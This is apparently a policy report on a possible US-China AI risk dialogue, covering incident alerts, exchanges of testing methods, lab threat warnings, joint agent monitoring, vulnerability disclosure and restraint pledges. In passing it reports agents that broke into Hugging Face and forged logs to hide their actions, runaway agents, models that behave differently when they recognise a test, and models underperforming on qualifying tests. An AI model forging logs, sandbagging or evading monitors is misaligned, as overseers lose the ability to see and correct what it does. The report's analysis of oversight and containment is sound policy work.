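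Under both explanations, a late or missing reply matters less for an alert than for a conversation. A written warning about an escaped agent is useful even if nobody replies, because the Chinese regulator can block the addresses while the leadership decides what to say. A question from Washington, however, needs a prompt answer. If an American hospital's systems went down and Beijing took four days to say whether a Chinese laboratory had lost control of an agent, American officials would have to decide how to respond without knowing.

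This is why several advocates of the channel, including Kelly and colleagues, care more about regular contact than about equipment. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body that would agree on definitions, share information regularly, set the procedure for alerts and review each incident afterwards. They model it on the talks about encounters at sea that the two armed forces have held since 1998, and argue that such talks last when they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. Officials who had worked through several small incidents together would know whom to call and what a normal report looked like.

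The maritime talks also show that a habit of meeting can be broken. China cancelled them in August 2022 in protest at Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. A dialogue about AI incidents could be cancelled in the same way, particularly while trade negotiators run it. Still, the maritime talks gave the two sides something to return to, which the 2015 cyber dialogue did not. The AI channel would be more likely to survive a quarrel if its duty officers exchanged a test message every day and a report on a minor incident every month, because silence from either side would then be clearly deliberate.

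## Exchanging technical information on tests, threats and software flaws

An alert reports one incident that has already begun. The two countries could also use the AI Dialogue to exchange technical information routinely, which might prevent some incidents and would give their specialists a reason to keep meeting. The plausible subjects are how to test models, who is misusing them, what AI agents are doing, and which software flaws AI has found.

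All of these exchanges face the objection that knowledge useful for defence is also useful for attack. Melanie Hart, a former State Department official, said in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) that China used the AI meetings held under Biden primarily "to gather information about the United States". A technical exchange would give China far more information worth gathering.

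The usual reply is to start with information that would do little harm in the wrong hands. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan calls this "selective sharing" and suggests beginning with limited details of worrying incidents, including details already public. Qi Haotian also wants small, well-defined steps, so that each side can see how the other behaves before anything sensitive is at stake. This approach works much better for some subjects than for others.

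### Testing models before release

Bessent put best practices for testing on the American agenda in November, and MacCarthy and Schonander had proposed much the same in July. Under their plan, each side would describe how it tests models for dangerous abilities and "red-teams" them, which means having people attack them to find weaknesses.

"Best practices" could cover a method, the test itself or the results, and these differ greatly in sensitivity. In AISI's simulated company network, the method covers how many attempts a model gets, how much computing power it may use and what counts as success. The test itself is the set of simulated machines, with their planted flaws and the 32-step route through them. The results are the scores and the records of where each model got stuck.

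Sharing test methods gives away little, because many of them are public. Anyone in Beijing can download Inspect, the software AISI uses to run its tests. In an official exchange, testers would mainly learn about each other's mistakes, which they rarely publish, such as settings that made a capable model look weak. At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested two topics: how to test a model that behaves differently once it recognises a test, and how to build sandboxes, the sealed-off computer environments in which testers run risky models. After the summer's incidents at OpenAI and elsewhere, laboratories in both countries would benefit from better sandboxes.

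Test items are riskier to share. A laboratory that obtained them could train its model on them, which would spoil the test and might also make the model better at hacking. If the items included real, unpatched flaws, the recipient could use them in attacks.

A rival can learn from test results how far ahead a developer is and which steps its model still fails. The United States would also give up more than China in an even exchange of results. American testers did not need China's permission to test GLM-5.2, because its weights are public, whereas Chinese testers cannot test Mythos 5, which Washington restricts to approved American users.

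The two governments could check each other's methods by running the same retired test on the same open-weight model and comparing scores. Ten attempts, the number AISI used on its networks, would be too few. If a model's true success rate is 50%, its score over ten attempts will typically be off by about 16 percentage points by chance (√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.16). With 200 attempts by each side, the typical error falls to about 3.5 points, and a gap of more than 10 points would suggest that the two teams were measuring different things. AISI reported a cost of $46 for one long attempt with GLM-5.2, so 200 attempts would cost each side about $9,200. Scores on closed models can't be checked this way, so a government could report whatever score suited it.

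CAISI is the obvious American body for this work, but China has no single equivalent. The nearest is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network formed in 2025 that includes Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has published its own tests of models' hacking ability. The association can compare methods but has no power over developers, so China's internet regulator would need to take part for the results to have any effect. The two countries could copy the joint exercises run by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments launched in 2024 without China. In these exercises, several institutes test the same models and compare their methods.

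The two governments will probably try this exchange first. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thinks arms control is the wrong framework for AI at this stage, partly because negotiators lack the necessary data. He considers standards and guidelines more realistic, and an exchange of methods fits that advice. The exchange could still stall for reasons unrelated to testing. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the disputes over AI chips and export controls were still unresolved after the two presidents met in November.

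### Warnings between laboratories

AI developers know things about attackers that governments do not. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026) points out that Anthropic caught the 2025 espionage campaign only because the attackers used its platform, which its staff monitor for abuse. Anthropic cannot observe an attacker who switches to another company's model.

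Suppose a criminal gang in a third country uses Claude to write emails that trick bank staff into giving up their passwords. Anthropic closes the gang's accounts, and the gang switches to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. If Anthropic sent Moonshot the gang's IP addresses, payment details and a few typical prompts, Moonshot could search its records for the gang's accounts and close them too. Chan wants the two countries to share this kind of information.

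The American idea that laboratories should "police themselves" seems to support the same approach, but Reuters attributed it to one unnamed person, in a report The Jerusalem Post published as *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. Neither government has published a proposal. The large American developers already share information about threats with one another through the Frontier Model Forum, which has no Chinese members. The closest Chinese counterpart is probably the AI Industry Alliance, through which 17 companies signed safety commitments in December 2024.

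Distillation is the biggest obstacle on the American side. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of large-scale distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Kratsios has also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to help create Kimi K3. The methods used to detect a hacker operating fifty accounts also detect a company copying a model through that many accounts. If Anthropic explained in a warning how it had spotted the gang, Moonshot could learn how to avoid detection. Anthropic could leave the explanation out, but Moonshot would then have less reason to believe the warning.

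Chinese laboratories have grounds for suspicion too. In March 2026 Beijing protested at reports that the Pentagon was discussing automated reconnaissance of China's power facilities with leading AI companies (Zhao, 2026, *Beijing expresses concerns over US plan to partner with AI firms*). According to an analysis published by Just Security, the Trump administration was probably open to companies running AI cyber operations on its behalf. An engineer at the Chinese laboratory Moonshot who received a tip from such a company might wonder whether it came from the company's safety team or from an American intelligence agency testing how Moonshot would react.

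The scheme also works badly against government hackers. If Anthropic sent a Chinese laboratory the details of a Chinese state operation, it would risk tipping off the operators, because Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services. American laboratories would probably share only cases that looked like ordinary crime, but they could easily misjudge one, because Chinese security agencies have also bought from hacking companies such as i-Soon.

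American competition law forbids rivals to agree on prices or divide up customers, but the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break it. A joint decision to refuse a class of customers or delay a release would be harder to defend, and "police themselves" could be read to include both. A 2015 law explicitly protects companies that exchange signs of cyber threats, but it excludes bodies that a foreign government controls, and Congress let it lapse in October 2025 before reviving it temporarily. The laboratories could ask the Justice Department to state in advance whether it would challenge a particular scheme.

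Export controls are a more serious problem. Z.ai has been on the US government's trade blacklist since January 2025, so American companies need a licence to send it technology that the export rules cover. The rules would almost certainly allow a company to send a list of a gang's email addresses, but they might not allow a description of how the gang got a model to write a working exploit. A company lawyer who was unsure would probably advise sending nothing. The rules can also change quickly. In June, Washington ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Fable and Mythos, and it later lifted the order for Fable. Chinese companies face their own restrictions on sending data abroad, including the ban on disclosing unpublished flaws to foreigners other than the product's maker.

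A laboratory that receives a warning can check part of it by searching its own records for the same addresses, but the sender cannot see whether the receiver closed the accounts, ignored them or passed them to an intelligence agency. Regular exchange therefore seems unlikely while the distillation dispute lasts, although laboratories could occasionally warn each other about clearly criminal groups. The two governments could help by publishing a short list of what laboratories may send each other without a licence.

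### Watching agents in real time

Craig Mundie has proposed that the US and China monitor the activity of AI agents in real time and build a joint framework to prevent attacks. According to TNW, he made the proposal on his own behalf, not for the administration. No detailed design is public, but much of what a monitoring system would need can be inferred from its purpose.

To stop an attack in progress, the system would have to record the agent's instructions, every command it ran, the addresses it contacted and the account responsible, and get this information to someone within minutes. The records would also have to be stored where the agent could not change them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by forging logs, so a monitor that relied on an agent's own records could miss the behaviour it was built to catch.

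The number of false alarms creates a privacy problem. Suppose developers in the two countries run 10 million agent tasks a day, of which 100 are attacks. A very good detector might catch 95% of the attacks and wrongly flag only 0.1% of the harmless tasks, but that would still be about 10,000 false alarms a day.

| | Tasks a day | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless tasks | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 |

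Fewer than 1% of the flagged tasks would be attacks. If each flag sent a record to the other country, about 10,000 harmless records a day would go to a rival government or its companies. People use agents to write software, read email and handle money, so those records would include trade secrets and private emails. Harmless agents are already hard to tell from dangerous ones. Several American banks say they cannot tell whether an agent entering an account is acting for the customer or has gone rogue, according to Greig and Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*.

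Espionage is an even bigger difficulty. A shared monitoring system would be one of the most valuable targets for any intelligence service. This danger is familiar because Salt Typhoon's hackers obtained information from the systems that American telephone companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. The two governments would also have to decide whether the system should cover their own hackers. Neither would accept a system that covered agents working for the NSA and the Ministry of State Security, but one that exempted them would miss the attackers that each country fears most.

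Coverage would be poor even if both governments agreed. Criminals would have a strong incentive to switch to privately run open-weight models, leaving mostly ordinary customers under surveillance. The system would still have the benefit of catching runaway agents from large laboratories, but those laboratories could monitor their own agents without sending anything abroad.

Neither government could check that the other's records were complete. A missing record might mean that nothing had happened, that a detector had failed or that an official had deleted it. This makes joint monitoring the hardest of these subjects, and it is very unlikely to happen in the form Mundie has described.

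A much smaller version might be workable. Each country would keep its own records, and the victim's government would use the incident channel to ask a narrow question, such as whether any American developer's agent had contacted a particular hospital's server between three and four in the morning. The question would reveal little beyond the fact that the hospital had a problem. The answers would be useful only if laboratories kept good records that could be searched quickly, and the two countries could discuss standards for such records without exchanging any.

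### Flaws in software that both countries use

AI models are now finding flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, faster than its maintainers, many of them volunteers, can easily handle. Neither government has publicly put coordinated disclosure on the agenda for the AI Dialogue, but both accepted the principle in 2015, when Obama and Xi welcomed a UN experts' report that asked states to encourage responsible reporting of flaws and to share information about remedies.

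Suppose a Chinese model finds a flaw in a free file-compression program that runs on servers in a Chinese bank and an American hospital. The model's developer reports the flaw privately to the two volunteers who maintain the program, and they give its main distributors a few days' notice so that everyone can release the patch at the same time.

The two governments do not have to exchange secrets, since American officials learn of the flaw when everyone else does. The sensitive details go only to the people who can repair the software, which largely answers the objection that defensive knowledge helps attackers. An agreement requiring each government to send the other its list of unpatched flaws would be far more dangerous and would not protect anyone sooner.

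Governments could still promise not to punish companies for reporting a flaw to foreign maintainers first. China's industry ministry punished Alibaba's cloud business for doing so with Log4j. Governments could also help pay for repairs. The maintainer of curl, a free data-transfer tool used in billions of devices, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws in January 2026 after a flood of worthless reports written with AI. American and Chinese laboratories that scan the same programs will also send many duplicate reports. An agreed format that includes proof of the flaw and a suggested patch would save maintainers a lot of time.

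National computer emergency response teams (CERTs) could help once a patch is out. The first CERT opened at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, after a worm disrupted much of the early internet. China's team is CNCERT, and CISA does similar work for the United States. Both belong to FIRST, a worldwide association through which such teams contact one another. In a typical exchange, one team reports that a server in the other's country is controlling infected computers and asks for help shutting it down. CNCERT has also worked with its Japanese and South Korean counterparts under a joint agreement since 2011, through several political quarrels.

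CISA and CNCERT could agree to warn operators in their own countries as soon as a patch appears for important software used in both, then tell each other about problems installing it. This could speed up installation, the slowest part of the process, during what OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage.

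But the teams are not neutral. CNCERT accused the NSA, in a technical analysis, of hacking China's time service, and CISA publishes warnings about Chinese hackers. They can reasonably exchange advice about published patches, but not details of unpatched flaws.

Outsiders can partly check whether companies disclose what they find. Maintainers know who has reported flaws to them and usually credit the finder in public. A company can also publish a digital fingerprint of its report on the day it finds a flaw. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but anyone can later match it to the full report and confirm the date. Anthropic did this for some of the flaws that Mythos found. These methods cannot reveal flaws that a company or a spy agency never mentions, and the governments would keep some of those secret for the reasons given in the earlier calculation on rediscovery.

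### The precedent of nuclear locks

The United States has faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s it began fitting some of its weapons with permissive action links, locks that stop anyone without the right code from setting the weapon off. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too, since a rogue Soviet officer with a usable bomb would endanger Americans. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, publicly described the American approach to weapon safety, partly so that the Soviets would hear about it.

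China asked for help with such locks in the 1990s, and the Clinton administration refused because it feared the details would reveal too much about American weapon designs. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who has compared these cases, attributes part of the difference to the technology. The early locks were simple enough for a general description to be useful. Later locks were built deep into the weapon, and explaining them properly would have required close technical work with the other side.

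Information about AI varies in sensitivity in a similar way. A description of how to build a secure sandbox is like the general idea of a lock, while the full records of a test on an unreleased model are like the wiring of an American warhead. A lock or a sandbox helps its owner keep control of a dangerous thing and is of little use for attacking anyone else, whereas a better hacking test can help a laboratory build a better hacking model. The safest course for the two governments is therefore to discuss containment before they discuss how to measure attacks.

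Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, from 1986 to 1997, defends the wider record of nuclear exchanges in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). Hecker writes that the laboratory showed a Chinese delegation its solar and geothermal projects in June 1979 and kept the visitors away from sensitive facilities. Hecker credits later cooperation with helping China build a modern nuclear regulator and protect its nuclear materials better. Hecker has spent a career on such exchanges and is bound to view them kindly, but the account also shows that Americans were gathering information too, which answers part of Hart's complaint. Harold Agnew, an earlier director, visited China's nuclear test site as a private citizen and took home rock samples for colleagues who wanted to interpret the seismic signals from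 Chinese tests.

These exchanges ended as relations worsened. The programme between the two countries' weapons laboratories ended in the late 1990s amid American accusations that China had stolen warhead designs. The two governments opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but official engagement has since lapsed, according to NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. Experts still met at the centre in July 2026. An exchange on AI testing could also lapse, so the two countries would do well to begin with information that stays useful even if the meetings stop.

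### How the four topics compare

The ratings below are rough judgements, based on the least sensitive version of each exchange that would still be worth having.

| Topic | Benefit | Exposure | Checkability | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways of testing models | Moderate: better tests and sandboxes in both countries, though much is already public | Low for methods, but high for test items and results | Fair: both sides can test the same open-weight model and compare scores | Fairly high: Bessent expects it, and it requires no concessions |
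| Warnings between laboratories | Moderate: criminals would find it harder to move from one country's models to the other's | Moderate: a warning can reveal how a laboratory detects misuse and distillation | Poor: the sender cannot see what the receiver does | Low for a regular scheme, because of distillation and export controls |
| Real-time monitoring of agents | Moderate: it could catch runaway agents early but would miss privately run open-weight models | Very high: records would contain private data and trade secrets | Very poor: neither side could tell whether records were missing | Very low: neither government would expose its own operations |
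| Coordinated disclosure of flaws | High: one patch protects users in both countries | Low if the finder tells only the maintainers | Fair: maintainers see the reports, but nobody sees the flaws kept secret | High between companies and maintainers, moderate for a joint government pledge |

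## Promises of restraint on targets and model releases

A promise of restraint requires a government to give up an option, unlike an exchange between American and Chinese testers about sandboxes. If Washington promises not to hack Chinese power stations, its military loses that option even if Chinese hackers remain inside the networks of American power stations. Each government therefore needs a way to check whether the other has kept its promise.

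In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the first treaty to limit nuclear tests. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries' instruments could detect. It left out underground tests, which were harder to tell from earthquakes, because the three countries could not agree on inspections. Most promises about AI and cyberattacks are more like a ban on underground tests, because violations would be hard to detect.

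### Sparing infrastructure, hospitals, banks and nuclear command

The US and Chinese governments have already accepted a norm limiting cyber attacks on critical infrastructure. Obama and Xi welcomed a 2015 report in which a UN expert group wrote that states should not carry out or knowingly support cyber activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure in breach of their obligations under international law. The General Assembly, without a vote, called on all states to follow the report, and UN members reaffirmed it in 2021. The norm is voluntary, and no inspectors enforce it.

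On 23 December 2015, the day the Assembly adopted the resolution, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. Nearly five years later, in October 2020, the US Justice Department charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Russia, which denies carrying out such attacks, had a member in the expert group.

Another gap in the norm is that it covers damage but not access. Volt Typhoon has caused no known disruption in American utilities, so Beijing could admit to the intrusions and still argue that it had broken no promise. *Before parity*, the China Books Review essay, proposes that Washington restate its red lines against Chinese targeting of civilian infrastructure and commit itself to the same restraint. The promise would be much more valuable if "targeting" included hidden access, but both countries' hackers would then have to leave networks they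 have spent years getting into.

Such a promise should cover any attack on a protected target, whether a person or an AI agent runs it. A hospital's engineers can see which commands an intruder ran, but they often cannot prove whether a person or an agent chose them. If the promise covered only AI, a government could use an agent to attack the hospital and claim that people had done it. Because an agent can enter a forbidden network without being ordered to, each government would have to build the limits into its agents as well as its orders.

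Some targets are much easier to promise not to attack than others. Disrupting civilian hospitals has little military value, and the laws of war already protect them. The US and Chinese economies are so closely linked that corrupted bank records in one could hurt the other. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment proposed in 2017 that the G20 countries promise not to tamper with financial data, a promise that would still let spies read it.

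Intrusions into nuclear command systems present the greatest danger. An officer who finds an intruder in the missile-warning system may fear that a first strike is coming, even if the intruder only wanted to read the files. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, recommended in 2014 that nuclear powers agree to stay out of one another's nuclear command systems. However, some of the satellites and networks that carry nuclear orders also serve conventional forces, so a military planner would want to disrupt them in a conventional war.

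Power and water systems are the hardest targets to place off limits, because a grid that supplies a naval base can be a lawful target in wartime, and hackers who wait until a war starts to break in may gain access too late for it to be useful.

A government has more reason to keep any of these promises when a violation is likely to be traced to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hidden access to a port's power supply is worth 10 units to a military and that public exposure would do it 25 units of harm. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below 10/25, or 40%. If the victim has a 60% chance of finding the intruder and then a 50% chance of proving who sent it, the chance of exposure is 30%. If the chance of proving who sent it rises to 80%, the chance of exposure rises to 48%, and cheating is no longer worthwhile.

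AI could raise or lower these figures. Agents that sort security alerts should help victims find intruders. But investigators have often identified hacking groups by their habits and home-made tools, and an intruder who leaves the work to a widely used model reveals less of both. Investigators also can't infer an intruder's country from the model's, since the group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used an American one.

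### The 2024 and 2026 statements on human control

Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in MacCarthy and Schonander). China had resisted a public declaration until then, according to GZERO Media.

No outsider can check whether either country is keeping this promise. That probably doesn't matter much, because a leader gains almost nothing by letting software launch the missiles. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side made its restraint conditional on the other's, and that the negotiators only had to settle when and where to announce it.

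That also makes Lima a poor model for harder promises. Chris McGuire, who led work on US-China AI policy at Biden's National Security Council, makes this point in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. McGuire calls nuclear weapons "a class of one" and expects neither country to give up the advantages of AI in any other military capability.

Even for nuclear weapons, the statement covers only the decision to use them, not the information behind that decision. A model could sort radar data and report incoming missiles to a president who has ten minutes to respond, and a human would still be in control. Sun Chenghao considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, according to AI Safety in China, and wants the two countries to agree on red lines within those systems. Sun would also bring in Britain, France and Russia. The South China Morning Post reported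 in May 2026 that the two governments might discuss the 2024 understanding in more detail, but their September announcements on AI did not mention it.

The understanding of November 2026 is broader and much vaguer. Bessent described it to CNBC the day after the Shenzhen meeting, AsiaOne reported. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later spoke only of launching a "major military operation". The first version would cover a drone choosing which way to turn, while the others might cover little more than the start of a campaign.

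China's published account of the meeting does not confirm any of these versions. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it "under human control". It does not mention military decisions, though it does record another joint decision, to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". Xi may have agreed to a general principle that Bessent then described more sharply, or Beijing may have preferred not to publicise the agreement. The omission is not a denial, but so far only the American side appears to have described the newer understanding, whereas both governments published the wording on nuclear weapons in 2024. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the new understanding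 will work.

Bessent did not mention cyber operations either. A cyberattack that blacked out a city would presumably count as a major military action, but espionage probably would not, and China's Ministry of State Security is not part of the armed forces. American policy gives little reason to assume that cyber operations are included. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires human judgement over the use of force but expressly exempts cyber systems.

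Even if the principle of human involvement did apply, it would rule out little. In the espionage campaign of 2025, Claude did most of the work, but people approved the main steps, so an official could truthfully say that humans had made the decisions. The principle would be most useful against automatic retaliation, in which a defensive system traces an attack to a foreign server and strikes back within seconds. The two governments could promise that a named officer will approve any counterattack on the other's networks. This would slow their response but help them avoid retaliating against, for example, a hospital whose server a criminal had taken over.

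### A waiting period before stronger models come out

One advantage of a promise about releases over a promise about hacking is that releases are public. *Before parity* proposes that a developer observe a "defensive catch-up period" when its model crosses a defined threshold well above the current state of the art. The United States would go first, and China would promise the same restraint for any Chinese model that overtook the American ones.

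The idea generalises Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, which gave selected defenders a head start. A delay alone achieves nothing, because flaws that nobody has looked for will still be there when it ends.

The wait would have to be fairly long. If finding a flaw and writing the patch took 20 days, and repairs then took a median of 32 days, as Verizon measured for certain exploited flaws, half of the repairs would still be unfinished on day 52. Z.ai's two-week wait would have ended before the patch existed. An American developer that waited two months would lose sales and, in what customers can buy, 29% to 50% of a four-to-seven-month lead over open-weight models, though it could keep training its next model in the meantime.

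The United States has the beginnings of such a system. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that an executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. Security agencies, working with CAISI, use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models qualify. The scheme is voluntary. Its secret threshold is also an awkward basis for a joint promise, because Chinese officials could not tell whether an American model had crossed it.

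According to the Asia Society analysis, the NSA, which both attacks and defends networks, is likely to insist on a major role in testing models before their release. A waiting period that keeps a model from criminals could give American spies weeks to use it before Chinese defenders had patched anything. China's Ministry of State Security could gain the same head start from a Chinese model. To reassure each other, the two governments would have to promise not to use unreleased models for attacks, but neither could check whether the other was keeping its promise.

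A developer could also evade the rule by claiming that a model finished in March was not ready until May, or by letting it underperform on the qualifying test. Outsiders would see the release date but not when the waiting period should have started.

China's government may be better placed to make developers wait before releasing models. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes a Chinese system of mandatory registration and testing for models. The system's early rules, however, were mainly about controlling information online. According to the Asia Society analysis, Beijing still has no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models, and no American agency is clearly responsible for decisions about releases.

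### Safeguards for open-weight models

Delaying release matters most for open-weight models because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. The developer can publish a safer version later, but anyone who wants the dangerous one will keep it.

This permanence also makes open models attractive to foreign users. A foreign bank that runs a Chinese model on its own machines does not have to send data to China, and neither government can cut off its access. Washington unintentionally drew attention to that benefit in June, when it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable. The Asia Society analysis suggests that the order may have pushed companies and governments abroad to look at Chinese open models.

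Open weights suit Chinese developers partly because export controls limit the chips they can use to serve customers, and a customer who downloads a model provides the chips to run it. Almost all Chinese models are open, which MacCarthy and Schonander describe as a strategy for embedding them in technology at home and abroad. The strongest American models are closed, and their developers earn money by charging for access. MacCarthy and Schonander therefore warn that China would see pressure over open models as an attempt to hold back its industry. Such pressure from Washington would also contradict its 2025 AI Action Plan, which praised open models for their "geostrategic value".

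Developers have safeguards short of a ban. They can train away a model's refusals, as an attacker would, and test the result, as OpenAI did before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. They can offer a model only through their own servers at first, or keep the version with the best hacking skills closed. They can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, but this works better for biology than for hacking, because recipes for pathogens are fairly separate from other knowledge, while skill at finding software flaws seems to come with skill at programming. MacCarthy and Schonander call the security of open models an unsolved technical problem and think the two countries could usefully work on it together.

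The same rule would cost the two countries very different amounts:

| Rule | Cost to the United States | Cost to China | Would a breach show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before releasing any model far above the state of the art | High: American developers would usually reach the threshold first | Low until a Chinese developer takes the lead | Partly: the release is public, but earlier secret use is not |
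| Wait before publishing the weights of a strong hacking model | Low: the strongest American models are closed | Moderate: the model would be older when customers got it | Yes, if the two sides agree on the test |
| Never publish weights above a fixed level of hacking ability | Moderate: Washington would have to reverse its support for open models | Very high: Chinese developers would lose their main way of winning users | Yes: anyone can download and test the model |

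The first two rules could be reasonably fair together, since American developers would delay their strongest closed models and Chinese developers would delay releasing their weights. The third would be the easiest to check, but Beijing has the most reason to refuse it. It would also become more restrictive every year, because ordinary programming tools will soon be able to reach a fixed capability level that only frontier models reach today.

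### Whether the talks should seek limits on AI itself

Some proposals go much further than delaying a release. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research until development can proceed safely. They make verification a key part of the plan because they assume the parties will not trust one another. Large training runs need big data centres, which are easier to find than a stolen password. But inspectors would need far more access than either government now allows.

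McGuire thinks modest limits may be possible later but opposes seeking them now. He argues that Beijing would refuse meaningful constraints while it believes it can catch up, and that nobody could verify its compliance. He wants Washington to tighten export controls until the American lead, which he estimates at eight months, grows to 18 or 24. He thinks China might then be frightened enough to want a deal that placed even "modest constraints" on American AI, and would comply for fear that superior American models would detect any cheating.

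This plan explains why China would want limits on American AI, but not why Washington would accept them once it was two years ahead. The plan might also fail before then, since *Before parity* argues that China has more reason to sabotage American laboratories the further behind it feels. McGuire does give a good reason to doubt that a bargain would come quickly. He notes that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions hastened the Soviet decline.

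MacCarthy and Schonander say McGuire would make such limits a goal of the dialogue, and they object that this would turn it into an arms negotiation. They think red lines and release restrictions should wait until smaller exchanges have restored some trust. Their criticism slightly misstates McGuire's position, since he wrote before the May summit that Trump should not try to reach an agreement there. All three want a narrow dialogue that leaves out export controls. However, McGuire thinks pressure would make limits possible later, while MacCarthy and Schonander think the two countries first need practice at working together.

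Sheehan would avoid the bargain. Under what he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country takes precautions for its own security, whatever the other does, and the talks help both to do it well. He says Americans should want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, for example. This approach needs no inspectors. It works for sandboxes, which a laboratory wants anyway, but less well for a two-month wait, which a developer may accept only if its competitors wait too. Sheehan accepts that the approach may not be enough.

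Trump's position makes binding limits unlikely for now. A few hours before meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he told other leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Turkey's state news agency reported the word as "globalist" instead of "robust" in Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also presented the speech as a rejection of global rules. If Trump objects only to "globalist" rules, he could still make a two-country deal, but if he objects to all robust regulation, he could hardly enforce one at home.

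Chinese officials could fairly see a double standard in the US government rejecting limits on its own AI while tightening them on China's. Days before the speech, the US Commerce Department had moved to stop data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil from giving Chinese customers advanced computing power without a licence, Business Standard reported.

A voluntary pledge to spare hospitals would fit either version of Trump's remark. A joint waiting period would be much harder, because Washington would have to make American companies hold back products as part of a deal with Beijing. The administration has shown that it will restrict a model when it sees an American security reason, as it did with Fable in June. If it ever imposes a waiting period, it will more likely do so for that kind of reason and then invite China to match it.
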